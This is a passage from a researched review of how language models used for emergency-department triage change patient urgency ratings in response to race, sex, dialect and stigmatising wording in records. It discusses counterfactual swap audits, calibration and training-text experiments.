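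Even an accurate base rate matters less as more is known about the individual patient. Once a scan has shown a tumour, the fact that most young women with such headaches have something else is irrelevant to that patient's place in the queue.

### What alignment training does to an association

Alignment training can stop a model from expressing an association without removing the association itself. Researchers therefore distinguish overt bias, which appears when a question is openly about race or sex, from covert bias, which appears when the question only implies a person's race or sex.

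*Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared two versions of Llama 3 70B trained on the same original text, only one of which also had alignment training. The aligned version showed less explicit racial bias but was more likely to associate the word "black" with negativity, guilt and weapons. The proposed explanation is that "black" can mean a colour or a race. When the prompt did not make clear which was meant, the aligned model behaved as if the word meant a colour, so any caution it had learned about race did not apply.

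When the prompts included racial names, the aligned model's rate of bias fell to 38.5%, where 50% would mean no preference. This suggests that training had slightly reversed the association rather than just suppressing it.

Soetan cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who reported that language models made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect, even after alignment training. A triage model might likewise treat "Black man" and "white man" identically in a record but rate a patient as less urgent if the record quotes them speaking a particular dialect. Neither of these studies tested triage, but both give a hospital reason to doubt that changing an explicit label will reveal every bias.

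Alignment can also shift medical associations in ways that seem unintended. Chen and colleagues compared several models with versions given different kinds of further training, including training on human feedback. None of the methods made the models' associations match who actually gets which disease. The methods shifted Llama 2 70B's preferences towards women and away from Black patients.

Such changes may come from the people who give the feedback. Liu and colleagues warn that trainers who have no measure of a model's existing biases may add their own. Ziems and colleagues point out that a project manager or client, rather than the annotators, often decides which values to reward. An audit of the finished model detects only the combined effect of text and alignment. If the text lowered a group's priority and alignment raised it by the same amount, the audit would detect no gap, but a later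 update to the alignment training could bring the gap back.

### How could anyone prove that the text is the cause?

Most of these studies tested a finished model and inferred how its training text had affected it. Wong, for instance, concludes that the models learned their error from training data, but did not examine any. That conclusion may well be right, but the results would be the same if the text had taught the models accurate facts about IIH and alignment training had taught them to avoid recommending unnecessary emergency visits.

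*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled medical experiment. The researchers trained nine small models from scratch, each on 89 billion word fragments, combining three model designs with three collections of text, one medical and two from general sources. They then gave the models cases of patients in pain and measured how the probability of prescribing opioids changed when the case mentioned ethnicity, sex or age.

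Models trained on medical text tended to prescribe fewer opioids to elderly patients than to patients of unstated age, while those trained on general text tended to prescribe elderly patients more pain relief. The text alone would not have been enough to predict the bias, because the models' design also mattered. Of the three models trained on one of the general collections, only the one with a Llama design leaned towards prescribing more opioids to every ethnic group except Asian patients.

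These models had at most 179 million adjustable numbers, while current ones have many billions. With only one model for each combination, some of the differences could be random. Because the three collections differ in many ways, the experiment can't show which passages were responsible.

To test whether particular passages cause a bias, researchers have to change them and train the model again. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for doing this with OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training text and saved copies from different points in training. The researchers choose a behaviour, find and edit the documents that might cause it, and repeat that part of the training from the last copy saved before it. In one test, the models were better at working out whom a pronoun referred to when its gender matched the stereotype for a profession. After the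 researchers swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions, the retrained models showed less bias.

Their experiments on facts help explain why word counts predict so little. To test how a model learns that Paris is the capital of France, they replaced the documents that mentioned both places. Across many such facts, the models learned fewer of them but still scored at least 30 percentage points above a simple baseline. Learning stopped only when they replaced every document that mentioned either term, which in some runs meant more than 40% of the text. Documents that mention both terms are therefore only one of several causes of what a model learns.

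Such experiments need careful controls. Nadkarni and colleagues ran each version several times because even training on identical text produced slightly different models. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which enlarged the text by about 59% and curbed the growth of bias. To check whether the extra text alone was responsible, the study also trained a model on text enlarged by duplicating random sentences, which reduced bias only slightly.

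A medical version could start with an open model and the passages in its training text that mention the sex of patients with IIH. Researchers would edit these passages so that women made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the patients, and make a control version with the same number of edits to unrelated passages. They would retrain the model several times on each version and give it Wong's case before and after alignment training. If the model sent fewer young women to the emergency room as the share of women among the patients in the text rose, and the control edits had no effect, the text would be a cause of the gap. If the gap appeared only after alignment, the text alone could not explain it.

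None of the studies described here has done this for triage. Outsiders can't do it for the models Wong tested, because they would need the companies' training text and saved copies of the models. A result from a small open model might not apply to a much larger one.

A hospital that fine-tunes its own model is in a better position because it controls that part of the training. It can remove a detail such as the patient's sex from the records, retrain the model and see whether a gap shrinks, as Guerra-Adames and colleagues did with their Boston model. Staff can still measure how associations the model learned before it reached the hospital affect their own cases, even if they can't trace those effects to a particular text.

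## Does changing a patient's race or sex change the urgency a model assigns?

In most language models that researchers have tested, changing a patient's race or sex sometimes changes the urgency level the model assigns. The direction varies between models, and the effect is often small. Researchers measure it with counterfactual swaps, which compare two versions of a case that differ only in the patient's race or sex. The flip rate is the share of these pairs in which the urgency level changes.

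Much of the evidence comes from MIMIC-IV-ED, a dataset covering about 425,000 emergency stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. It records each patient's complaint, vital signs and race, the ESI level the nurse assigned, and whether the hospital admitted the patient. Several teams have used it, so their results are less independent than they look. A quirk in how this hospital's nurses write down complaints would affect all of those results.

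### A test with 18,714 cases

Young and Matthews used this dataset for EQUITRIAGE, which tests what happens when only the patient's sex changes. They built 9,368 short cases from the records, each giving the patient's age, sex, complaint, vital signs, history and medications. The dataset contains no names, so they added a first name typical of the patient's sex and race. For 9,346 of the cases, they made a second version with the opposite sex and a new name, and left everything else the same. The other 22 had complaints that make sense for only one sex, such as prostate problems.

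Five models from five companies each assigned an ESI level to all 18,714 cases. All five had flip rates above 5%, the most that Young and Matthews had decided before the test to treat as ordinary variation.

| Model | Flip rate | Female version less urgent, per 1,000 pairs | Male version less urgent, per 1,000 pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 52 | 47 | 1.11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 67 | 50 | 1.34 |
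| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 82 | 38 | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 61 | 66 | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 210 | 228 | 0.92 |

The two middle columns are calculated from the published flip rates and ratios. Young and Matthews describe DeepSeek's result as undertriage of women, at 2.15 times the rate for men, but swapping the patient's sex can't show which version was given the right urgency level.

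None of the five models triaged patients well. They matched the nurse's level in only 35% to 44% of cases, and they rarely assigned level 1. Gemini assigned it to 1.6% of cases, while nurses assigned it to 16.8%. The cases leave out things a nurse would notice, such as whether the patient can walk or is struggling to breathe.

### Frequent flips and one-sided flips

Nemotron changed its answer more than three times as often as any other model, but the male and female versions received the less urgent level about equally often. DeepSeek changed its answer far less often, and about two-thirds of its changes gave the female version the less urgent level.

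With Nemotron, any patient's place in the queue may depend on a detail that shouldn't matter, but a woman is about as likely to gain from it as to lose. With DeepSeek, the losses fall mainly on women. For every 1,000 pairs, the female version lost out 44 more times than the male version.

The ratio can also mislead, because models with very different ratios can have net effects of similar size. Gemini's ratio was 1.34 and Nemotron's was 0.92, but Gemini's net effect was 17 per 1,000 against women and Nemotron's was 18 per 1,000 against men. Nemotron flips so often that even a slight tilt affects about as many people. Its tilt is probably real, since the 95% confidence interval for its ratio (0.87 to 0.98) excludes 1. The slight tilts of GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral could be due to chance.

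Some of the flips may have nothing to do with the patient's sex. Young and Matthews gave Gemini the same 499 cases twice, and it changed its answer on only two, so randomness explains little of its flip rate. But a model can be stable on identical text and still react to any small change in wording. To check this, they replaced each patient's name with another typical of the same sex and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. DeepSeek changed its answer in 9.9% of cases, nearly as often as when both name and sex changed, but with almost no tilt (a ratio of 1.02). When they kept the name and changed only the sex, the ratio was 1.57.

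Most of DeepSeek's flips seem to come from a general sensitivity to wording, but their tendency to go in one direction does depend on sex. The direction of the flips is therefore better evidence of bias than their number, and a flip rate of 12% doesn't mean that sex affected 12% of patients.

Gemini's results are harder to interpret. Changing only the name flipped 18.5% of its answers, more than changing name and sex together. Young and Matthews suggest that the model's answers are more stable when the name and sex match. However, the name-only test also used matching names, and they ran it through a different online service from the main test, which may account for some of the flips. They didn't repeat identical cases with the other four models, so some of Nemotron's 43.8% could be random.

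### Is a patient's sex medical evidence?

The gap was widest for chest pain. DeepSeek gave the female version the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the male version in 10. Gemini's ratio was 4.83. Young and Matthews had expected an equally strong effect in psychiatric cases, but the ratios there were only 1.45 and 1.20.

Some of this could be reasonable. Heart attacks are more common in men than in women of the same age, so a man with chest pain is somewhat more likely to be having one. Swapping the patient's sex therefore changes medical information as well as a label, and the model may be responding to that information. Even then, as in Wong's headache case, a lower probability justifies a longer wait only if the remaining risk is small enough.

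The results by age don't fit this explanation well. The difference in heart attack rates narrows with age, but Gemini's ratio rose from 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 to 1.66 for those aged 45 to 64 and 2.13 for those over 65. These ratios cover all complaints, so chest pain alone might follow a different pattern. DeepSeek's results for abdominal pain are also hard to justify medically. It gave the female version the less urgent level 2.41 times as often as the male version, although women can have emergencies that men can't, such as a pregnancy outside the womb.

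The models also don't simply repeat the known failures of human care. Young and Matthews cite research on heart attacks in which women under 50 died in hospital more than twice as often as men of the same age, with no significant gap after 74. The Gemini pattern is also the opposite of Wong's results, in which young women with headaches were rated less urgent but 65-year-olds weren't. A hospital that tested only one complaint or one age group could easily miss the patients its model disadvantages.

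The sex gap also varied by race. Each swap kept the patient's race the same, so Young and Matthews could compare the gap between racial groups. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.92 for Black patients, 2.14 for white patients, 2.47 for Asian patients and 2.79 for Hispanic patients.

### Good calibration can hide unequal treatment

Young and Matthews also checked whether each urgency level meant the same thing for women and men. For each level a model assigned, they compared the shares of female and male cases that ended in admission, transfer to another hospital or death. A model is well calibrated by sex if these shares match.

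DeepSeek did very well on the calibration check. At level 2, the shares were 58% for female cases and 57% for male cases, and at level 3 both were 43%. Its largest gap at any level was 1.3 percentage points, the joint lowest of the five models and well under the three-point limit Young and Matthews had set in advance. But DeepSeek also had the strongest tilt against women, so an auditor who looked only at calibration would have approved it despite that bias.

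A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model puts 400 women at level 2, of whom 232 (58%) turn out to need admission, and 500 at level 3, of whom 215 (43%) do. Suppose also that 44 of the women at level 3 would have been at level 2 if their records had said "male". They are borderline cases, so assume half of them, 22, need admission.

If the model had treated these 44 women as it treats men, level 2 would contain 444 women, of whom 254 (57.2%) needed admission, and level 3 would contain 456, of whom 193 (42.3%) did. Each rate would be less than one percentage point lower than the actual rate. The calibration results would therefore barely change, although 44 women waited longer because of their sex.

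Calibration doesn't settle whether the model was right to use sex as evidence. DeepSeek's nearly equal admission rates are consistent with a real difference in risk between men and women. If women were instead just as sick as men with the same notes, and the model still moved some of them down, the women left at each level would be slightly sicker than the men there, and more of them would need admission. But the example shows that an unjustified shift of this size would still leave the rates nearly equal. Admission is also only a proxy for need.

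### Race and sex together

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) took patients from a small public sample of the Boston dataset and wrote 12 versions of each, one for each combination of six racial categories and two sexes. This gave 2,280 cases. The table shows the average ESI level that seven models assigned to four of the 12 groups. Lower levels are more urgent.

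| Model | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.05 | 2.58 | 2.75 | 2.58 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.10 | 2.71 | 3.00 | 2.52 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.78 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 2.33 |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | 2.93 | 3.11 | 3.02 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.51 | 2.48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 2.90 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| o3-mini | 2.86 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.87 |

The first five models all rated Black patients as more urgent than white patients of the same sex, and the differences by race were statistically significant. The gap between white and Black men was almost half a level for GPT-4o-mini but only a twenty-fifth of a level for Llama, which would rarely affect anyone's place in a queue. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences by race, by sex or by the two combined.

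GPT-4o-mini and the two Claude models also assigned women higher urgency than men, whereas DeepSeek and the newer Gemini model assigned them lower urgency in EQUITRIAGE. So language models do not consistently undertriage women.

Testing race and sex separately can hide large gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet rated white women only 0.10 of a level more urgent than white men, but the gap between Asian women and Asian men was 0.45. In the study's detailed results, white men were the lowest priority for only three of the seven models, and for one of those three they tied with Asian men. Lee and colleagues nevertheless write that white men were consistently the lowest priority across all the models.

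Lee and colleagues also compared language models with conventional machine learning. After seeing 40 similar past cases in the prompt, a language model matched the recorded urgency level for 67.8% of Boston patients, while the better of two conventional methods matched it for 59.3%. When the past cases came from one Korean hospital and the test patients from another, the figures were 71.8% and 45.4%. The researchers compared only accuracy and didn't run the race and sex swaps on the conventional methods, so the study doesn't show which kind of system is fairer.

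A second study, *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), found that newer, openly available models also tended to rate Black patients as more urgent than white patients. The study is mainly about teams of models working together, but it first tested five models independently on 120 Boston cases, changing only the race label. The assigned urgency differed in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Llama gave the Black version the more urgent level 99 times and the white version 11 times. For Phi-4, the most balanced model, the counts were 63 and 26.

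The models were about equally accurate for the Black and white versions, so an audit that compared only accuracy would have missed the gap. But the counts come from 12 runs of each of the 120 cases, so a few unusual cases could strongly affect them.

### The largest audit, and some small effects

The largest audit, by a Mount Sinai team led by Mahmud Omar, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

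Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental-health assessments six to seven times as often as the symptoms warranted. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and often recommended basic tests or no tests for those with low or middle incomes.

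The effect on urgency seems to have been much smaller than the effect on mental-health referrals. An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), used 500 cases written by a language model. In it, describing the patient as Black, homeless, Indigenous or transgender raised the probability of an "urgent" answer by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. When the models were analysed separately, only two of the nine showed significant differences in urgency.

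For mental health, all nine did. GPT-4o's score for recommending an assessment was 73% higher for homeless patients than for the same patients without a label. The urgency question offered only "urgent" and "non-urgent" as answers, so it may have missed smaller shifts, such as those between neighbouring ESI levels.

Neither race nor gender made a significant difference in the 960 responses from the test of ChatGPT Health. But according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the results didn't rule out differences large enough to matter to patients. If half the responses concern each group, a simple comparison can easily miss a gap of five or six percentage points. Most of the effects on urgency in the larger audits are smaller than that.

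Published studies may also exaggerate the problem. *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* (Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies, and only four reported no significant bias. The reviewers judged several of the 38 to be at moderate risk of selective reporting, partly because researchers who find a bias may be more likely to report it. None of these audits covers the strongest current models, so their numbers are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how any model on sale today would behave.

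### Why do models favour patients whom nurses rate as less urgent?

Romero Milà and colleagues found that nurses tend to rate Black patients as less urgent than similar white patients. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million visits, in which Black men were 41% more likely to be undertriaged than white women. Many language models instead rate Black patients as more urgent, so they have not simply copied nurses' habits.

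Lee and colleagues suggest that alignment training is responsible. Developers train models not to disadvantage minorities, which may push them too far the other way. That would explain why GPT-4o-mini and the Claude models favour both women and Black patients, but not why DeepSeek, which has also had alignment training, disadvantages women. Chen and colleagues found that further training shifted Llama 2's disease associations away from Black patients, which also doesn't fit this explanation. Researchers could test it by running the same swaps on a model before and after alignment training.

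The models may instead have learned to associate being Black with serious illness. Medical writing often reports that Black patients have higher rates of certain diseases, such as high blood pressure, and reach hospital later. A model could then treat the label "Black" as a sign that the patient is sicker than the notes suggest.

Omar and colleagues questioned GPT-4o about 40 cases in which it had recommended a mental-health assessment only after they added a label. They judged the bias to be explicit in 30 of these cases. The model often argued that marginalised groups are more vulnerable and that doctors overlook their problems, but such explanations are weak evidence of what caused an answer. When challenged, GPT-4o withdrew 20 of the 30 recommendations.

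Comparing different complaints could help separate these two explanations. An association between race and disease should change the urgency assigned to chest pain more than to a broken wrist, while a general tendency to favour minorities would probably change both. Researchers could also state in both versions that the patient has high blood pressure. If the racial gap then shrank, the model had probably been using race to infer the patient's history.

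Part of the effect may come from mentioning an attribute at all. Clinicians tend to write down a patient's sexual orientation when they think it matters, so a model may treat any mention of it as a clue. In the earlier Omar study, one case concerned a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental-health assessment when the patient was described as gay or transgender, but also when the patient was described as heterosexual. The word "heterosexual" had this effect in four of the paper's five example cases.

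To measure the effect of mentioning race, a test needs a version of the case with no racial label. Without one, nobody can tell whether mentioning race raised the Black patient's urgency or lowered the white patient's. Omar and colleagues included one and found that Black patients were rated slightly more urgent than patients with no label.

The comparison with nurses may also be misleading. A nurse sees and hears the patient, while the model in a swap test gets the patient's race or sex from a single word, and models may react differently to dialect than to an explicit label. The figures for nurses also come from comparing different patients, rather than the same case with only the race or sex changed.

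A fairer comparison would give nurses and models the same written cases with the same labels swapped. If nurses also rated the Black version as more urgent, the difference to explain would be between written tests and real waiting rooms, rather than between nurses and models.

These explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different models. The cause matters to a hospital that plans to adapt a model to its own records. Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a model to imitate nurses, and it rated women's cases as slightly less urgent, which is consistent with other evidence about human triage. So a general model that favours Black patients might start to disadvantage them after training on nurses' decisions.

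Fine-tuning can also make a model less sensitive to such details. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, researchers added details such as race, insurance or time of arrival to children's emergency cases, one at a time. This changed 16.0% of the original model's answers, but 5.3% after the model was fine-tuned on cases labelled with the urgency levels nurses had assigned. Those figures combine increases and decreases in urgency across many kinds of detail, so they don't show what happened to the racial gap. Repeating the race swap at several points during fine-tuning would show whether the gap shrinks, disappears or reverses.

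### Is extra urgency a benefit?

A patient who gets a more urgent level usually sees a doctor sooner, but others then wait longer. Suppose a patient moves from 12th to 7th in a queue in which each person takes ten minutes. She waits 50 minutes less, and five other people each wait ten minutes more. The total waiting time is unchanged, so the move does some good only if she is sicker than the people she passed, and a racial label alone is a poor reason to think she is.

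A patient rated more urgent because of her race or sex may move ahead of others in the same group. In Wang and colleagues' test, Llama rated the Black version of a patient more urgent than the white version in about 7% of comparisons and less urgent in about 1%. If it treated real patients the same way, most Black patients would gain nothing, and some would wait longer behind the few who were moved up.

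The extra urgency could offset nurses' undertriage of Black patients, but only by accident. The models in Wang and colleagues' test tended to assign too little urgency overall, so raising the urgency for the Black version of a case brought it slightly closer to the recorded level in four of the five models. However, the gap in nurses' decisions varies between hospitals and is mainly among lower-risk patients, while the gap in models' answers depends on which model the hospital buys. A hospital that wants to correct its nurses' bias can measure that bias, decide on a correction and say openly what it is doing.

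Moving a patient up can also harm her, because she may get tests, procedures or a hospital stay that she doesn't need, each with its own risks. One case in the earlier Omar study was a 70-year-old with high blood pressure and severe chest pain spreading to the back, which can be a sign of a torn aorta. At least five of the nine models added a mental-health assessment when the patient was Black or homeless, although two physicians saw no reason for one. If staff took this as a hint that the pain was psychological, they might delay the scan that could save the patient's life.

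## Do the words in a patient's record change who is seen first?

A language model that doesn't use race or sex can still rank one group of patients below another, because clinicians write about the groups differently. Records contain opinions as well as measurements. A doctor may note that a patient "refused" a scan or "claims" to be in pain, and that opinion influences whoever reads the note next. Researchers use the term "stigmatising language" for wording that doubts, blames or belittles a patient.

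Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients miss their tablets equally often, but doctors write "non-compliant" about 80 people in group A and only 30 in group B. A model that lowers the priority of anyone with that word in their file will move down 80 people from group A and 30 from group B. A counterfactual test that changes only the patient's race would miss this disparity, because the word stays in the record. Hiding race from the model wouldn't prevent it either.

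In *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022) found stigmatising language about diabetes, substance use or chronic pain in one in 40 hospital admission notes. It appeared more often in notes about Black patients than in those about White patients.

Stigmatizing language still appears in notes drafted by software that listens to the consultation. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes at a Californian health system with the versions that clinicians signed. At least one term from a list of 251 potentially stigmatizing terms appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the signed versions. Clinicians deleted 4,014 such terms but added 7,253, including "refused", "unreliable" and "poor historian" (a patient who gives an unclear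 account). The true rates are probably much lower, because the list includes ordinary medical words such as "control", which made up more than a third of the matches in the drafts.

Biased wording affects human readers. *Words Matter*, which describes a training workshop for health professionals, cites a 2018 experiment in which medical students and junior doctors read a case about a patient with sickle cell disease. Those who read a version with biased language were less likely to recommend opioid pain relief.

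### Patients who later got worse

The UT Southwestern study, led by Philip Jarrett, used 221,556 comparisons to test whether details like these also change which patient a model chooses to treat first. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the team used emergency records from Stanford Medicine and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Three openly available models compared pairs of patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, predicting which was more likely to deteriorate and deciding who should go first. Before the researchers added any such details, all three models identified the higher-risk patient at rates well above chance.

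The researchers then added a detail to the summary of the patient who would deteriorate, and asked again. They tried 18 kinds of detail. Alexander reports these results:

| Detail added | Effect on the model's choice |
|---|---|
| Frequent emergency visits | Moved away from the patient who got worse in up to 9.4% of comparisons, with some harm in every model and at both hospitals |
| Psychiatric history | Moved away in up to 9.5% |
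| Stigmatising instead of neutral wording | Did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points |
| Race, language or insurance | No consistent harmful change |

The 9.4% and 9.5% are the worst results for any combination of model and hospital, so the usual effect was smaller. How much the effect matters depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. A model that picked the right patient in 70 of 100 pairs would get 20 more right than guessing would. If a label reversed nine of those 70 correct choices and corrected no others, the model's score would fall to 61, and it would lose almost half its advantage over guessing.

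Only one patient in each pair deteriorated, so the researchers knew which of a model's two answers would have served the patients better. In most counterfactual swaps, researchers don't know this. It also helps that they didn't need to treat a nurse's urgency level as the correct answer, because nurses may react to the same labels.

The known outcome has two limitations, though. It belongs to a real patient whose summary the researchers altered, and nobody knows what would have happened to a similar patient who actually visited the department every few weeks. And because they added the detail to the summary of the patient who got worse, the test counts anything that lowers priority as harm, even if it is good evidence of lower risk. If frequent visitors deteriorated half as often as other patients who looked equally ill, a model that correctly allowed for this would still do badly on the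 test.

Real patients who visit emergency departments often, or who have a psychiatric history, don't seem to be at lower risk. In *Frequent Users of Hospital Emergency Departments in Korea Characterized by Claims Data*, 11.6% of frequent users died, compared with 3.5% of occasional users. Age probably explains some of that gap, as the frequent users were 12 years older on average. *Analysis of emergency department visits for all reasons by adults with depression* found that US hospitals admitted 21.1% of emergency patients with depression and 12% of those without, although some admissions were presumably for the depression itself. Unlike Jarrett's team, neither study compared patients who looked equally ill on arrival, but both make it hard to defend a model that treats either label as a sign of lower risk.

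Emergency staff make a similar mistake, called diagnostic overshadowing, when they attribute a physical symptom to a patient's mental illness. Shefer, Henderson and colleagues (2014) interviewed 39 doctors and nurses at four UK hospitals for *Diagnostic Overshadowing and Other Challenges Involved in the Diagnostic Process*, and the staff described misdiagnoses and delays it had caused. A model trained on what clinicians write could learn to make the same mistake.

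### One sentence of doubt

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested wording more directly in *Artificial Intolerance*. Experts wrote a neutral case for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia (a disorder that causes widespread pain). The researchers then replaced one to 21 phrases or sentences in each case with versions that expressed doubt, blame or contempt, without changing the vital signs or laboratory results.

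| Type | Stigmatising version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" |
| Blame | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" |
| Contempt | "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | Has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and usually needs opioids for them |

Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose one of four plans for each patient. Some plans involved scarce resources. For cirrhosis, the least intensive plan was to remind the patient to take his medicines, and the most intensive was to admit him to hospital and refer him for a transplant assessment. A model scored 0 for the least intensive plan, 100 for the most intensive and 50 for either of the other two.

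All nine models recommended less intensive care when a patient's record contained stigmatising language. A single sentence produced a statistically significant change, and the effect grew as the researchers added more. Language expressing doubt affected treatment most. Fibromyalgia was the most affected condition, perhaps because no laboratory test can confirm it and the model has little information except the patient's account. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed their recommendations most and GLM-5.0 least.

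A significant effect here may still be small. The researchers made 128 versions of each text by varying the patient's name, age, gender and race (or, for sickle cell disease, sexual orientation). That gives thousands of answers for the one-sentence test, enough to detect a small shift, but they all come from four underlying cases. The wording had a much larger effect than any demographic detail, which fits Jarrett's finding of no consistent harm from adding race. But changing up to 21 passages is also a much bigger edit than changing a name.

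A lower score doesn't always mean worse care. For sickle cell pain, 4 mg of hydromorphone, a strong opioid, received the top score and 1 mg received an intermediate score. A doctor might reasonably start with the smaller dose. The experiment shows that wording changes the recommendation, but without data on patient outcomes it can't show that each change would have hurt the patient.

Huang and colleagues also had the models fill in a ten-item questionnaire about their attitude to the patient, including how much they respected him and how likely he was to exaggerate. The answers became more negative in every model and for every condition. One item was how likely the patient is to ignore medical advice, and a note that blames him for missed doses would naturally change that answer. Attitudes were also a poor predictor of who lost care, since they worsened most for sickle cell disease, the condition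 for which treatment changed least.

### Irrelevant wording or relevant history?

A psychiatric history or drug use can be both stigmatising and medically important, so a model that ignored such details would be unsafe. For example, someone who injects heroin is at risk of overdose and of serious infections of the blood and heart, and a triage nurse should know about the drug use.

Some of the paired wordings in Jarrett's study differ in clinical facts as well as tone. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These describe different patients, and the second is in more immediate danger. Another contrasts an "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months", which is negative only if the reader interprets it that way. The extra harm of 1.4 to 7.1 points therefore can't all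 be due to tone. In the heroin example, this makes the result more worrying, because the added facts are a reason to see the patient sooner.

Huang and colleagues controlled the facts more tightly, but not perfectly. In one of their pairs, one version describes a movement test as "limited by discomfort" and the other describes it as showing "poor effort". The laboratory results are the same in both, but the examiner has reached a different conclusion about why the patient stopped moving.

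Another way to judge whether a detail is relevant is to see whether it changes doctors' decisions. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, rewrote descriptions of patients to change their gender or make them sound more emotional or uncertain. Physicians and five models then decided whether each patient could stay at home, needed an appointment, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

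The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. In these cases, accuracy fell by 14.2 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-32B, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, 3.6 for GPT-4o and 1.3 for MedGemma-27B. The physicians' own accuracy barely changed, but selecting cases this way almost guaranteed that. The models' losses are still informative, because a rewrite probably did not change the medical picture if most physicians gave the same advice. The models are fairly old. The study also checked only yes-or-no decisions, so it could have missed changes in how quickly a physician wanted to see the patient. The result matters particularly for health apps and online portals, where patients describe their own symptoms and may lose out because of how they write.

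*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* takes a more cautious approach by separating details with no plausible medical relevance from those, such as substance use, that clinicians need to review before anyone calls the model's reaction a bias. When the researchers added current or past substance use to a case, the original model made 19.9% of cases less urgent and 6.5% more urgent, a net downward shift of 13.4 percentage points. When they added that the patient did *not* use substances, the net shift was still 8.5 points downward. More than half of the effect may therefore come from simply mentioning substance use, and medical risk would not justify that part.

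### Other signs of social position

Many ordinary details also hint at a patient's income or background. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* tested 32 of them, including insurance, neighbourhood crime and missed appointments, on 220 Boston emergency records. GPT-4o mini assigned an ESI level to each case with no added detail, with a favourable version of a detail ("lives close to the hospital") and with an unfavourable one ("lives over an hour away"). For three-quarters of the details, the average level differed significantly between the two versions. Some other details moved the level in the same direction with both versions.

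The study's best example is arrival by ambulance, which the model treated as a sign of serious illness. At the same level of urgency, White patients in the Boston records were more likely than Black patients to have come by ambulance. A model that gives ambulance arrivals extra priority would favour White patients even if the record did not mention race.

Arrival by ambulance may still be useful evidence, because people often call an ambulance when they feel very ill. The added sentences were meant to contain no medical information, but some still do. In one, the patient left hospital within the past two weeks, and in another, she is afraid of her partner. A nurse could reasonably act on either.

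Signs of disadvantage don't always lower a patient's priority. In the audit that tested substance use, mentioning homelessness raised the urgency rating in 15.6% of cases and lowered it in about 2.6%. A hospital can't assume that a model which gives lower priority to frequent visitors will do the same to poor people.

### Is the fault in the record or in the model?

A biased input is a record that contains an unfair or false judgement. Biased training means that a model has learned to give some detail too much weight, or the wrong kind of weight. If a nurse doesn't believe a woman's account of her pain and writes down 3 out of 10 instead of 9, even a perfectly trained model may make her wait. If the nurse correctly records 17 visits but the model treats them as a sign that the patient isn't really ill, the record is fair and the fault is in the model.

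Expressions of doubt are harder to classify. The clinician who wrote that a man "is insisting" on his pain had seen him, so a careful reader with only the record might reasonably treat that doubt as weak evidence against his account. A model could therefore lower the man's priority without having learned any prejudice against him. Whether it should do so depends on how often such doubts are right and whether clinicians are quicker to doubt some groups than others. Neither Jarrett's team nor Huang and colleagues measured this.

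Huang and colleagues changed the input in their experiments, so their results show that words in a record can change a decision. The results don't show where the models learned to react that way. Huang and colleagues suggest the models learned it from text written by people, which is plausible. They also think differences in training explain why some of their nine models reacted more than others, but the models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training.

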